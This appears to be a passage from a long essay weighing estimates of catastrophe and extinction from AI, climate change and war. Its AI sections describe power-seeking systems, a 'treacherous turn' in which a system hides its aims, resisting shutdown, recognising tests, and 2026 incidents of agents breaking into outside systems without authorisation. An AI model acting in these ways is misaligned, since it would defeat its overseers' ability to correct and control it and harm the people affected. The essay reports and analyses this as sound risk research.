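*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best-known official assessment of AI risks, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It reports that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These test results do not show that a novice could succeed, because a model may answer difficult biology questions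 very well and still not give a beginner the practical skill to carry out laboratory work.

The misuse argument probably supports estimates of catastrophe better than estimates of extinction, because few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, including themselves.

### Loss of control

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most detailed versions of the second argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

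A system like this would have a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because money, computers and influence are useful for almost anything. If its objective conflicted with what people wanted, it would also have a reason to stop them from correcting it, as Ord feared.

An AI system might end up with the wrong objective because developers don't choose its objectives directly. They train it until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, and several objectives could produce the same good behaviour in training. Grey and Segerie describe systems that follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose, and a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims until it is capable enough to pursue others.

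Carlsmith rejects a popular shortcut in the argument, that humanity's fate would depend on a more intelligent AI just as the fate of chimpanzees depends on more intelligent humans. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people design and train AI systems.

Seeking power is also much easier than getting it. A system might break into computers, steal or earn money, run many copies of itself and pay or deceive people into helping. But factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and its opponents would have AI of their own. Even a system that outperforms any individual worker may be less capable than a large organisation.

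Carlsmith expects early failures to serve as warnings. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and a serious AI failure might lead to new laws, product recalls or even an international ban. These corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from each failure. They could also fail if the safer systems were more expensive or less capable, because careless developers would have an advantage.

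Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that competition between the United States and China would lead each side to cut back on safety to avoid falling behind. But they don't think China is yet racing to build superintelligence, so a full race may still be avoidable.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each one a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so that he could multiply the probabilities together.

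| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
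| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total the most. Carlsmith doubts the third because ordinary testing might reveal many dangerous tendencies and training might remove them. He doubts the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the defeat of humanity.

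Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith about just these two premises can get a very different result without holding an extreme view about any single step. Raising both from 40% to 70% increases the product from 5.1% to 15.7%, and lowering both to 20% reduces it to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can explain only part of the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would still give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or given more weight to disasters that don't fit the six premises.

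The same arithmetic helps to locate his disagreement with the superforecasters. If the first premise is certain and the rest of his original figures stay the same, the product is 7.9%, still far above the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction on a similar assumption. (The outcomes differ, since people could survive a permanent loss of power.)

A common objection to this kind of calculation is that splitting a claim into many steps pushes the answer down. People hesitate to say 99%, and their caution compounds with each step. If they give 90% to each of ten steps that are all nearly certain, the combined probability is only 35%. People may also fail to imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened. If misaligned AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the next step might look much more likely than it does today.

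Carlsmith takes this seriously and repeats the calculation with three premises, to which he assigns probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result is again about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also points out that his original figure is a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if some of the premises were false. But a single direct guess can be too high, because it is easy to overlook how many separate things would have to go wrong.

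The calculation resembles a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a landmark American study of reactor safety from 1975, which broke a major accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method works best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues think it needs a lot of adapting for AI, because a general-purpose system works in open-ended conditions and can fail in ways nobody listed. Carlsmith's probabilities are also personal judgements, and he says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The calculation is much more useful for showing people where they disagree than for measuring the risk.

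### RAND's study of extinction

Carlsmith's last steps concern a loss of power, whereas a study published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

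The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. For nuclear war, it imagined an AI that could launch every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland either. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, although such a war would be a catastrophe by any definition.

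Vermeer's team was less certain about disease. They thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, because an AI would have to find and kill them after the society that supplied its electricity and repairs had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely but could not rule it out.

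The scenario of deliberately heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. RAND called this a true extinction threat. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. It was unclear what AI would contribute, since people could in principle make the gases without it. Making so much in secret would also be extremely hard.

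An AI can't kill anyone without some physical means, so Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would also help if AI turned out to be harmless. An AI could also combine ways of killing people. The Sociable quotes RAND's example of a disease that wouldn't need to be as deadly because nuclear weapons would then destroy the remaining population centres.

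According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction in any of the scenarios: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer says that extinction could not happen by accident, but that developers might plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

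The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that a more intelligent AI would not have to use any of the three methods RAND studied. It also argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

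The example leaves out the rest of the German invasion. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the example doesn't explain how an AI would reach a comparable position. But the general point is sound, because someone who wants to rule a population doesn't need the means to kill all of it. One reader fairly objected that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods of causing extinction. RAND's findings are a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk of rapid extinction, especially through nuclear war, but they have much less bearing on Carlsmith's fifth premise, which requires only that humanity lose power.

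An AI also may not need to aim at extinction to cause it. Carlsmith, like the worried teams in the 2022 tournament, mentions that a powerful system might destroy what people need to survive out of indifference. The system would already have to control a great deal of industry, so this argument is about what might follow a loss of control.

### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents they were testing or training had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation, sometimes by breaking into them. Axios describes recent agents as having acted "autonomously and maliciously". "Autonomously" is easier to justify than "maliciously", because an agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task does harm but may not wish to harm people.

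These cases support part of the argument about loss of control, because they show that an agent can pursue a task by means its developers did not permit, and that the barriers around a test can fail. It is now much harder for sceptics to argue, as they could before 2026, that such behaviour occurs only in artificial experiments.

The disclosed incidents are still far from what specialists mean by a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which applies when "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". In the disclosed cases, the companies could still stop the agents. According to Axios's account of the same report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to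 real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Bengio and colleagues published that judgement in February 2026, so it does not account for the incidents disclosed later that year. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Tests may therefore miss dangerous abilities, which makes the incidents more worrying. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the preconditions for misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith doubted his third premise partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and models' awareness of tests weakens that reason.

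Other assessments are similarly cautious about what the evidence shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking the abilities that would make a loss of control possible, such as whether a system can copy itself or resist being shut down. Evidence of one such ability doesn't show that a system has all of them, or that it would use them together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, which describes the strength of the evidence and can't be converted into a percentage. It still recommends monitoring the separate abilities and studying how they interact.

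*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to think about the connection between incidents and risk. It defines a gap, *G*, between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and stop them:

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>

The incidents suggest that some agents became capable of things their developers were not ready to prevent. But nobody has units for measuring either the agents' capabilities or developers' ability to control them, and even a growing gap between the two does not prove that control is inadequate. According to the analysis, the gap does not provide a probability of an existential outcome.

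How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that is not. Suppose a person thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. If such incidents were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the estimate should rise to about 14%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, because clumsy agents would cause such trouble in either world, it should rise to about 6%. Nobody knows the right ratio, so two reasonable people could draw quite different conclusions from the same disclosures.

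The incidents could even lower the risk. Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. Warnings have now come, and the premise becomes less likely if companies and governments act on them, but if they mostly carry on as before, one of his main reasons for optimism looks weaker.

### AI as a normal technology

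The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new method may appear quickly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around it. This delay would give people time to notice problems and keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They would put more effort into making society resilient, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks that criminals might launch with or without AI.

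Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the probabilities in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by using a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroid strikes. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person is good at this kind of judgement. They therefore think that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on these numbers, and should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

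Much of this criticism is right. Jackson and colleagues, who want better numerical models of AI risk, agree that most work on catastrophic risks from AI is still qualitative and that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Vermeer was also sceptical that forecasts of extinction were useful for policy, and his team chose to study what an AI would physically have to do instead. (Kapoor helped to write the International AI Safety Report and Narayanan advised on it, so their disagreement with more worried researchers is not a matter of having missed the evidence.)

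Carlsmith replies that people's decisions rest on assumptions about the future even when they refuse to state probabilities. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk were small, or at least not worth reducing. A rough estimate, given with reasons, at least lets others see the assumptions behind that decision. This answers people who ignore the risk because there is no reliable estimate of it. It is a less effective answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend action, but mostly action that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

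Whether such measures would be enough depends on how quickly AI can become dangerous. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories is good evidence that AI will not transform the whole economy at once, but weaker evidence about how soon an agent inside an AI company could become dangerous, since that agent does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. The 2026 incidents included agents that reached outside systems during tests. AI companies also use coding agents to develop better AI. Rendall and colleagues think this could be an early stage of a process in which each generation speeds up work on the next, though they acknowledge that procurement and production may slow the wider effects.

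AI also doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that more limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale or let them make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and answer that people have learned to control other widespread and dangerous technologies. But people usually had many chances to learn from accidents with those technologies. The comparison with electricity is reassuring only if AI failures also stay small long enough for people to correct them.

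## Climate models and estimates of deaths from warming

Warming already kills people, whereas AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. To estimate how many people warming could kill by 2100, researchers project how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how far the planet will warm in response, how much harm the warming will do (to harvests, for example), and how many people will die as a result. The first two projections draw on energy statistics and well-tested physics, and different groups reach similar answers. The last two depend heavily on how rich, healthy and well governed the world is at the time. Estimates of deaths therefore range from a few hundred thousand a year to several billion in total.

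### From emissions to warming

In 2025 people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to the latest Emissions Gap Report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) (summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). UNEP thinks it is too soon to tell whether emissions have peaked.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so the temperature depends mostly on how much people have emitted in total. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, which allows a quick check on the computer models. The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Another 75 years at the present rate would add about 1.5°C, for a total of 2.9°C by 2100.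 UNEP projects 2.8°C under current policies, and temperatures could keep rising after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

The table compares projections for 2100 from UNEP and the Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) lists UNEP's projections in full, and the Climate Action Tracker's are from its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

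| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker | Climate Action Tracker's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| Keep the pledges that don't depend on outside help | 2.7°C | no figure | no figure |
| Keep all pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | no figure | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
| Also meet every net-zero target they have announced | 2.1°C | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |

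The two columns measure slightly different things. Tandon and Keating (2025), in the Carbon Brief article *UNEP*, explain that UNEP's main figures in the 2025 edition were the levels that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. The Climate Action Tracker gives the middle of the range. If UNEP did the same in 2026 as in 2025, its middle estimate for current policies is somewhat below 2.8°C. This may be why Borenstein (2026), in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*, reports 2.6°C from another UNEP study published seven weeks earlier.

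The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because UNEP uses some of the Climate Action Tracker's data. However, the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, made a similar projection in 2025, with an average of 2.8°C and a range of 2.3–3.4°C, according to E&E News' *95% chance global temperatures surpass 2 degrees*.

These projections are much lower than those of a decade ago. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that in 2015 the Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C. UNEP has put the 2015 projection at both "just below 4°C" and 3–3.5°C. Almost all of the fall came before 2021. Since then, the Climate Action Tracker's projection under current policies has stayed at 2.6–2.7°C, as progress in some countries has cancelled out reversals in others. UNEP estimates that recent changes in American policy alone could add 0.1–0.2°C.

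Part of the long-term improvement may only correct an old exaggeration. *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* describes how many researchers treated RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as "business as usual". Its designers had meant it to represent the 90th percentile of outcomes without climate policies. It assumed a century dominated by coal, but global coal use has been roughly flat since 2013. Hausfather, who wrote the paper, thinks nobody can know how much of the change is due to cheaper clean energy and better policy, and how much to scenarios that were never likely. Ord counted the lower emissions path as a real gain in safety, so he may have given people's efforts slightly too much credit.

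### The chance of 4°C or more

Even if everyone knew future emissions exactly, the amount of warming would still be uncertain. Climate scientists call the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide the climate sensitivity, *S*. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. The likely range that Ord cited, 2.5–4°C, has at least a two in three chance of containing the true value, and a wider range of 2–5°C has at least a nine in ten chance. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the concentration before industrialisation and *C* the later one, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

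Δ*T* = *S* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>).

Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds the same amount of warming. A concentration that eventually brings 2.7°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C would bring 3.6°C if it is 4°C, and 4.5°C if it is 5°C. The differences by 2100 would be smaller, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully, and take longer when sensitivity is high.

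Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* gives a middle estimate of 2.6°C of warming if governments meet only their targets for 2030 and 2035, with a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more. A bell-shaped curve fitted to those two figures puts the chance of at least 4°C at about 2%, and a curve with a longer upper tail puts it at about 3%. Current policies lead to a middle estimate of 2.7°C, and with the same spread, the chance of at least 4°C is 3–5%.

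These are rough calculations, and the result depends heavily on the middle estimate. Hausfather cites a survey in which 58% of IPCC authors saw at least an even chance of 3°C or more by 2100. If 3°C is the middle estimate, the same curves give an 8–11% chance of 4°C.

Two things could make high temperatures more likely than the curves indicate. Warming may cause soils and forests to release more carbon, and Hausfather reports that, on the highest estimates of this effect, a moderate emissions path could end with as much carbon dioxide in the air as the next-higher path. Governments could also abandon their climate policies, for example if the world split into hostile blocs that subsidised their own coal. But Hausfather thinks policies are considerably more likely to get stronger than to stay unchanged until 2100. Warming of 4°C this century is therefore unlikely, but well within the range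 that a careful government would plan for.

### From warming to deaths

The best evidence on deaths concerns heat. Death certificates seldom list it, so researchers compare the number of people who die on hot days with the number who die on mild ones. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment of climate and health, used such comparisons in 2025 to estimate that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. The 2026 edition gives 540,800 a year for 2016 to 2023, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026). It attributes 68% of these deaths, about 369,900 a year, to climate change; the rest would probably have happened anyway. The averages cover different years, and heat deaths reached a record 710,000 in 2023, so the small drop between editions doesn't show that heat is becoming less dangerous.

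This counts only heat deaths, not the net effect of temperature. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Zhao and colleagues linked about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold, more than nine times as many as to heat. Warmer winters prevent some of these deaths, though many have other causes, such as poor heating, that warming would only partly offset.

In 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. It attributed 95,000 of them to undernutrition in children, 60,000 to malaria, 48,000 to diarrhoea and 38,000 to heat among older people. The projection assumed that economies would keep growing and medicine would keep improving, and it left out wars, economic crises and most floods. The heat figure already looks too low, because the Lancet Countdown's current estimate of heat deaths due to climate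 change, for people of all ages, is nearly ten times as high.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimates that if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, changes in temperature will cause 83 million extra deaths over the century, after subtracting the deaths from cold that warming prevents. If warming stays at 2.4°C, the total is about nine million. Current policies lead to a temperature much closer to the lower scenario, so the 83 million figure should be quoted with the 4.1°C it assumes. Even 83 million is about a tenth of the 800 million deaths that count as a catastrophe, and those deaths would be spread over eighty years. But Bressler, too, left out deaths from famine, infectious disease and war.

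*Planetary Solvency* (2025), by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and scientists at the University of Exeter, gives far higher estimates of deaths. It associates 2°C of warming by 2050 with more than two billion deaths, and 3°C by 2050 with more than four billion.

| Source | Deaths | Conditions | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown, 2026 | 369,900 a year | Heat deaths due to climate change, 2016–2023 | Every cause except heat; lives saved by milder winters |
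| WHO, 2014 | 250,000 a year | 2030–2050, with continued economic growth | War, economic crisis, most floods |
| Bressler, 2021 | 83 million in total | 4.1°C by 2100 | Famine, disease, war |
| Bressler, 2021 | 9 million in total | 2.4°C by 2100 | The same |
| Actuaries, 2025 | More than 2 billion | 2°C by 2050 | No calculation of who dies from what |
| Actuaries, 2025 | More than 4 billion | 3°C by 2050 | The same |

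The actuaries' numbers are levels of severity in a risk table, like the categories an insurer uses to sort possible losses. They don't come from a model of how warming causes deaths through its effects on harvests and disease, so nobody can check them the way one can check Bressler's. The temperatures are also a problem, because to reach 3°C by 2050 the world would have to warm more in 24 years than it has since the nineteenth century.

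The weakness of the numbers is clearer in the row for 2°C, because that much warming is harder to dismiss as unlikely. Tandon and Keating report that UNEP gave a 21–33% chance that warming would pass 2°C by 2050. If the actuaries' table were a forecast, there would be at least a one in five chance of two billion deaths by the middle of the century. The WHO's projection of 250,000 deaths a year adds up to five million over its twenty years, 400 times fewer than the actuaries' figure. Disasters that the WHO left out could explain some of the difference, but the actuaries would need to show how those disasters would kill so many people at a temperature only about 0.6°C above today's.

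The actuaries can reasonably defend their general approach. Pension funds and insurers start with what could ruin them and work backwards, because planning for the average outcome wouldn't protect them from bankruptcy. Most climate damage models also leave out abrupt changes. These are good reasons to investigate the worst cases, but they don't show that two billion deaths is the right estimate for one of them.

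### A retracted estimate of economic damage

Deaths from warming also depend on income, since poorer countries can afford less food, medicine and air conditioning. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published a widely quoted estimate in *Nature*. They calculated that past emissions would leave world income 19% lower by the middle of the century than it would have been without climate change. With high emissions, the loss would be about 62% by 2100. A network of central banks used the work in its scenarios for testing the financial system.

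Other economists then found that the result depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. Without those data, the estimated loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic showed that Kotz and colleagues had understated the uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as separate evidence. After Kotz and colleagues corrected their data and changed their method, their estimate for the middle of the century moved only from 19% to 17%. But the changes were too extensive for a correction, so they retracted the paper in December 2025.

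The retraction removes one of the most prominent reasons to expect an enormous economic loss. It doesn't show that the loss will be small, as a 23% loss, the critics' estimate, would still be a far deeper and longer slump than most countries have ever had. The Lancet Countdown, WHO and Bressler estimates of deaths don't rely on the retracted paper. But the paper does show how fragile a damage estimate for 2100 can be, since data from one country with less than 1% of the world's people could change it by a factor of almost three.

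### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), the risk researcher Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. They cite studies which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more much less often than its likelihood would justify. They also think researchers usually examine one kind of harm at a time and so miss how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could make each other worse.

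Kemp and colleagues give extreme heat as one example. About 30 million people live in places where the annual average temperature is above 29°C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion could live in such places by 2070, though Kemp and colleagues don't predict that those people will die. They want researchers to study what would happen to the states, farms and (in some cases) nuclear arsenals in those regions, and they ask the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

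Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They objected that the paper relied on emissions scenarios that had become implausible, including the one behind the figure of two billion. They thought extreme scenarios had received too much attention, because thousands of climate impact studies had used RCP8.5 or a similar scenario.

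Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". The world could become very hot without very high emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected, and severe damage could begin at lower temperatures if societies are fragile. They also rejected the worry that research on disasters makes people give up hope.

Both sides have a point, partly because they describe different gaps. Burgess and colleagues are right that researchers have used very high emissions scenarios too freely, and Hausfather's account of RCP8.5 supports them. But researchers can assume extreme emissions and still estimate only, say, the average wheat harvest. They have neglected the chain of consequences that could follow if several harvests fail together and governments fall. Hausfather also supports the reply on one point, since 4°C of warming is hard to rule out even under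 current policies. Neither side gives a probability of catastrophe in this debate, though, and a lack of research doesn't by itself make an outcome more likely.

### A tipping point in the Atlantic

One of the most important possible tipping points is in a system of currents in the Atlantic. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. This is partly why western Europe is so mild. Rain and melting ice from Greenland add fresh water to the northern Atlantic, which makes the surface water lighter and less likely to sink.

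The weaker the current gets, the less salt it carries north, which weakens it further. The oceanographer Henry Stommel described this loop in 1961 with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Let the strength of the current be

*q* = 1 − *s*,

where the 1 stands for the drive from the difference in temperature between the tropics and the north, and *s* for the drag from the north's lower salt content. In a steady state, the fresh water entering the north, *f*, has to balance the salt that the current brings:

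*f* = *s* × *q* = *s*(1 − *s*).

When *f* is 0.16, *s* is 0.2 and the current runs at 80% of full strength. Raising *f* to 0.24 reduces the current to 60%, and raising it by just 0.01 more reduces the current to 50%. This is the model's limit, because *s*(1 − *s*) can't exceed 0.25. If any more fresh water arrives, no steady northward current is possible and the flow collapses. It doesn't restart when *f* falls back to 0.24, because without the current nothing brings the salt back north. Someone who had watched the current weaken gradually before the collapse could easily have expected it to keep weakening gradually.

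The real ocean is much more complicated, and nobody knows exactly where its threshold is. Knowable Magazine reports that some models show an abrupt shutdown that would be irreversible for many generations, but others do not. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that a collapse would not happen before 2100. A shutdown would cool northern Europe, shift the tropical rains and make farming harder in many places at once, even though the planet's average temperature would change little.

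Other systems have lower thresholds. At 1.5°C the world loses at least 70% of its coral reefs, and at 2°C about 99%, according to Dawn. Losing the reefs would be terrible for the people who depend on them but would not threaten most of humanity. So knowing that a system has a tipping point is little help in estimating deaths, which depend on what changes and how much food it affects. But because of tipping points, estimates based on gradual warming could be too low.

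### Why estimates of climate extinction are low

Harm from warming is more certain than harm from AI, but people who estimate extinction risks generally consider climate change a much smaller one than AI. Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change was a hundredth of his estimate for AI, and Halstead thought the chance that warming would kill everyone was close to zero.

There are good reasons to think warming is very unlikely to kill everyone. Singer and the RAND team both noticed that even a very hot planet would have cool regions, and humanity would go extinct only if nobody survived in any of them. Warming also takes decades, so people have time to move, plant different crops, build sea walls and reconsider their use of fossil fuels. And warming can't counter people's efforts to survive, as Ord feared an AI might. Harm from warming is more certain, but that doesn't make extinction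 likely.

Bill Gates made a popular version of this argument in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo from October 2025. He called climate change a serious problem but wrote that it "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that people will be able to live and thrive in most places. He asked governments to judge their policies by how much they improve lives, especially in poor countries, instead of concentrating on temperature and emissions. In support, he cited a finding from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when expected economic growth in poor countries is included.

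Many climate specialists objected to Gates's memo. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to choose between fighting poverty and fighting warming, since the world can afford both. The climate scientist Michael Mann thought Gates had things backwards, because nothing threatens poor countries more than the climate crisis. The Climate Action Tracker, which did not address the memo, calls the consequences of 2.7°C of warming "catastrophic and unbearable".

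Gates is probably right about extinction, and few of the critics disputed this. His reliance on growth to protect people is less convincing, because warming may slow that growth. The Lancet Countdown estimates that heat led to the loss of 573 billion hours of work worldwide in 2025, and that the lost income equaled 3.2% of economic output in Africa and 0.2% in Europe. "Most places" also leaves out some whole countries. On low-lying islands, "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to a UNEP report quoted by Health Policy Watch.

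### Famine and social collapse

All the reassuring arguments assume that societies will keep functioning well enough to adapt, and food shortages are the most likely reason they wouldn't. A harvest can fail in one summer, even though average temperatures rise slowly. Most traded grain comes from a handful of regions, and heat or drought could strike several of them in the same year. Governments then tend to protect their own citizens first, as Russia did when it banned wheat exports in 2010 after a severe heatwave.

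If several large exporters did this together, countries that import much of their food might be unable to buy it at any price. Hunger could bring down governments, and people who tried to leave might find the borders closed, so habitable land in Canada or Siberia would not help them. The breakdown could then spread to things that adaptation depends on, such as fertiliser factories, ports, seed companies and irrigation. The world would be much less able to cope with a second bad harvest. Such a crisis could also lead to war. The death estimates from the WHO and Bressler do not include this sequence of events.

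The world has some protection against a worldwide collapse in crop production. Farmers feed roughly a third of the world's grain to animals, and governments could redirect much of it to people in an emergency. Countries also hold food stocks, and farmers can change what they plant the following year. Most teams in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war, not warming, was the most likely cause of such a collapse.

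The famine argument is much stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance of 4°C of warming by 2100, and a 20% chance that this much warming would start a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 1%, which is not small. Kemp and colleagues would put it somewhat higher, because they think collapses could also begin at lower temperatures. For the chance of an existential catastrophe to be Ord's 1 in 1,000, one in ten of these collapses would have to be permanent. Extinction would require hunger and disorder to reach every farming and fishing community on Earth, including those where the growing season had become longer.

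## The record of past wars and the odds of nuclear war

Wars happen every year, unlike AI takeovers or shutdowns of the Atlantic currents, and researchers have long counted the dead. The most widely used counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that states took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946, and that organised violence killed about 244,600 people. For 2024, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reports 61 such conflicts, and Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports about 187,000 deaths. The totals are approximate, and Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) puts the 2025 death toll at more than 255,000 using data from the same programme.

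Two wars account for much of the total. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of battle deaths worldwide. Deaths from one-sided violence rose more than fivefold to 76,500, mainly because a paramilitary force in Sudan massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. The number of conflicts between states also rose, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, another record. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود* reports that a provisional count for the first four months of 2026 is nearly double the count for the same months of 2025.

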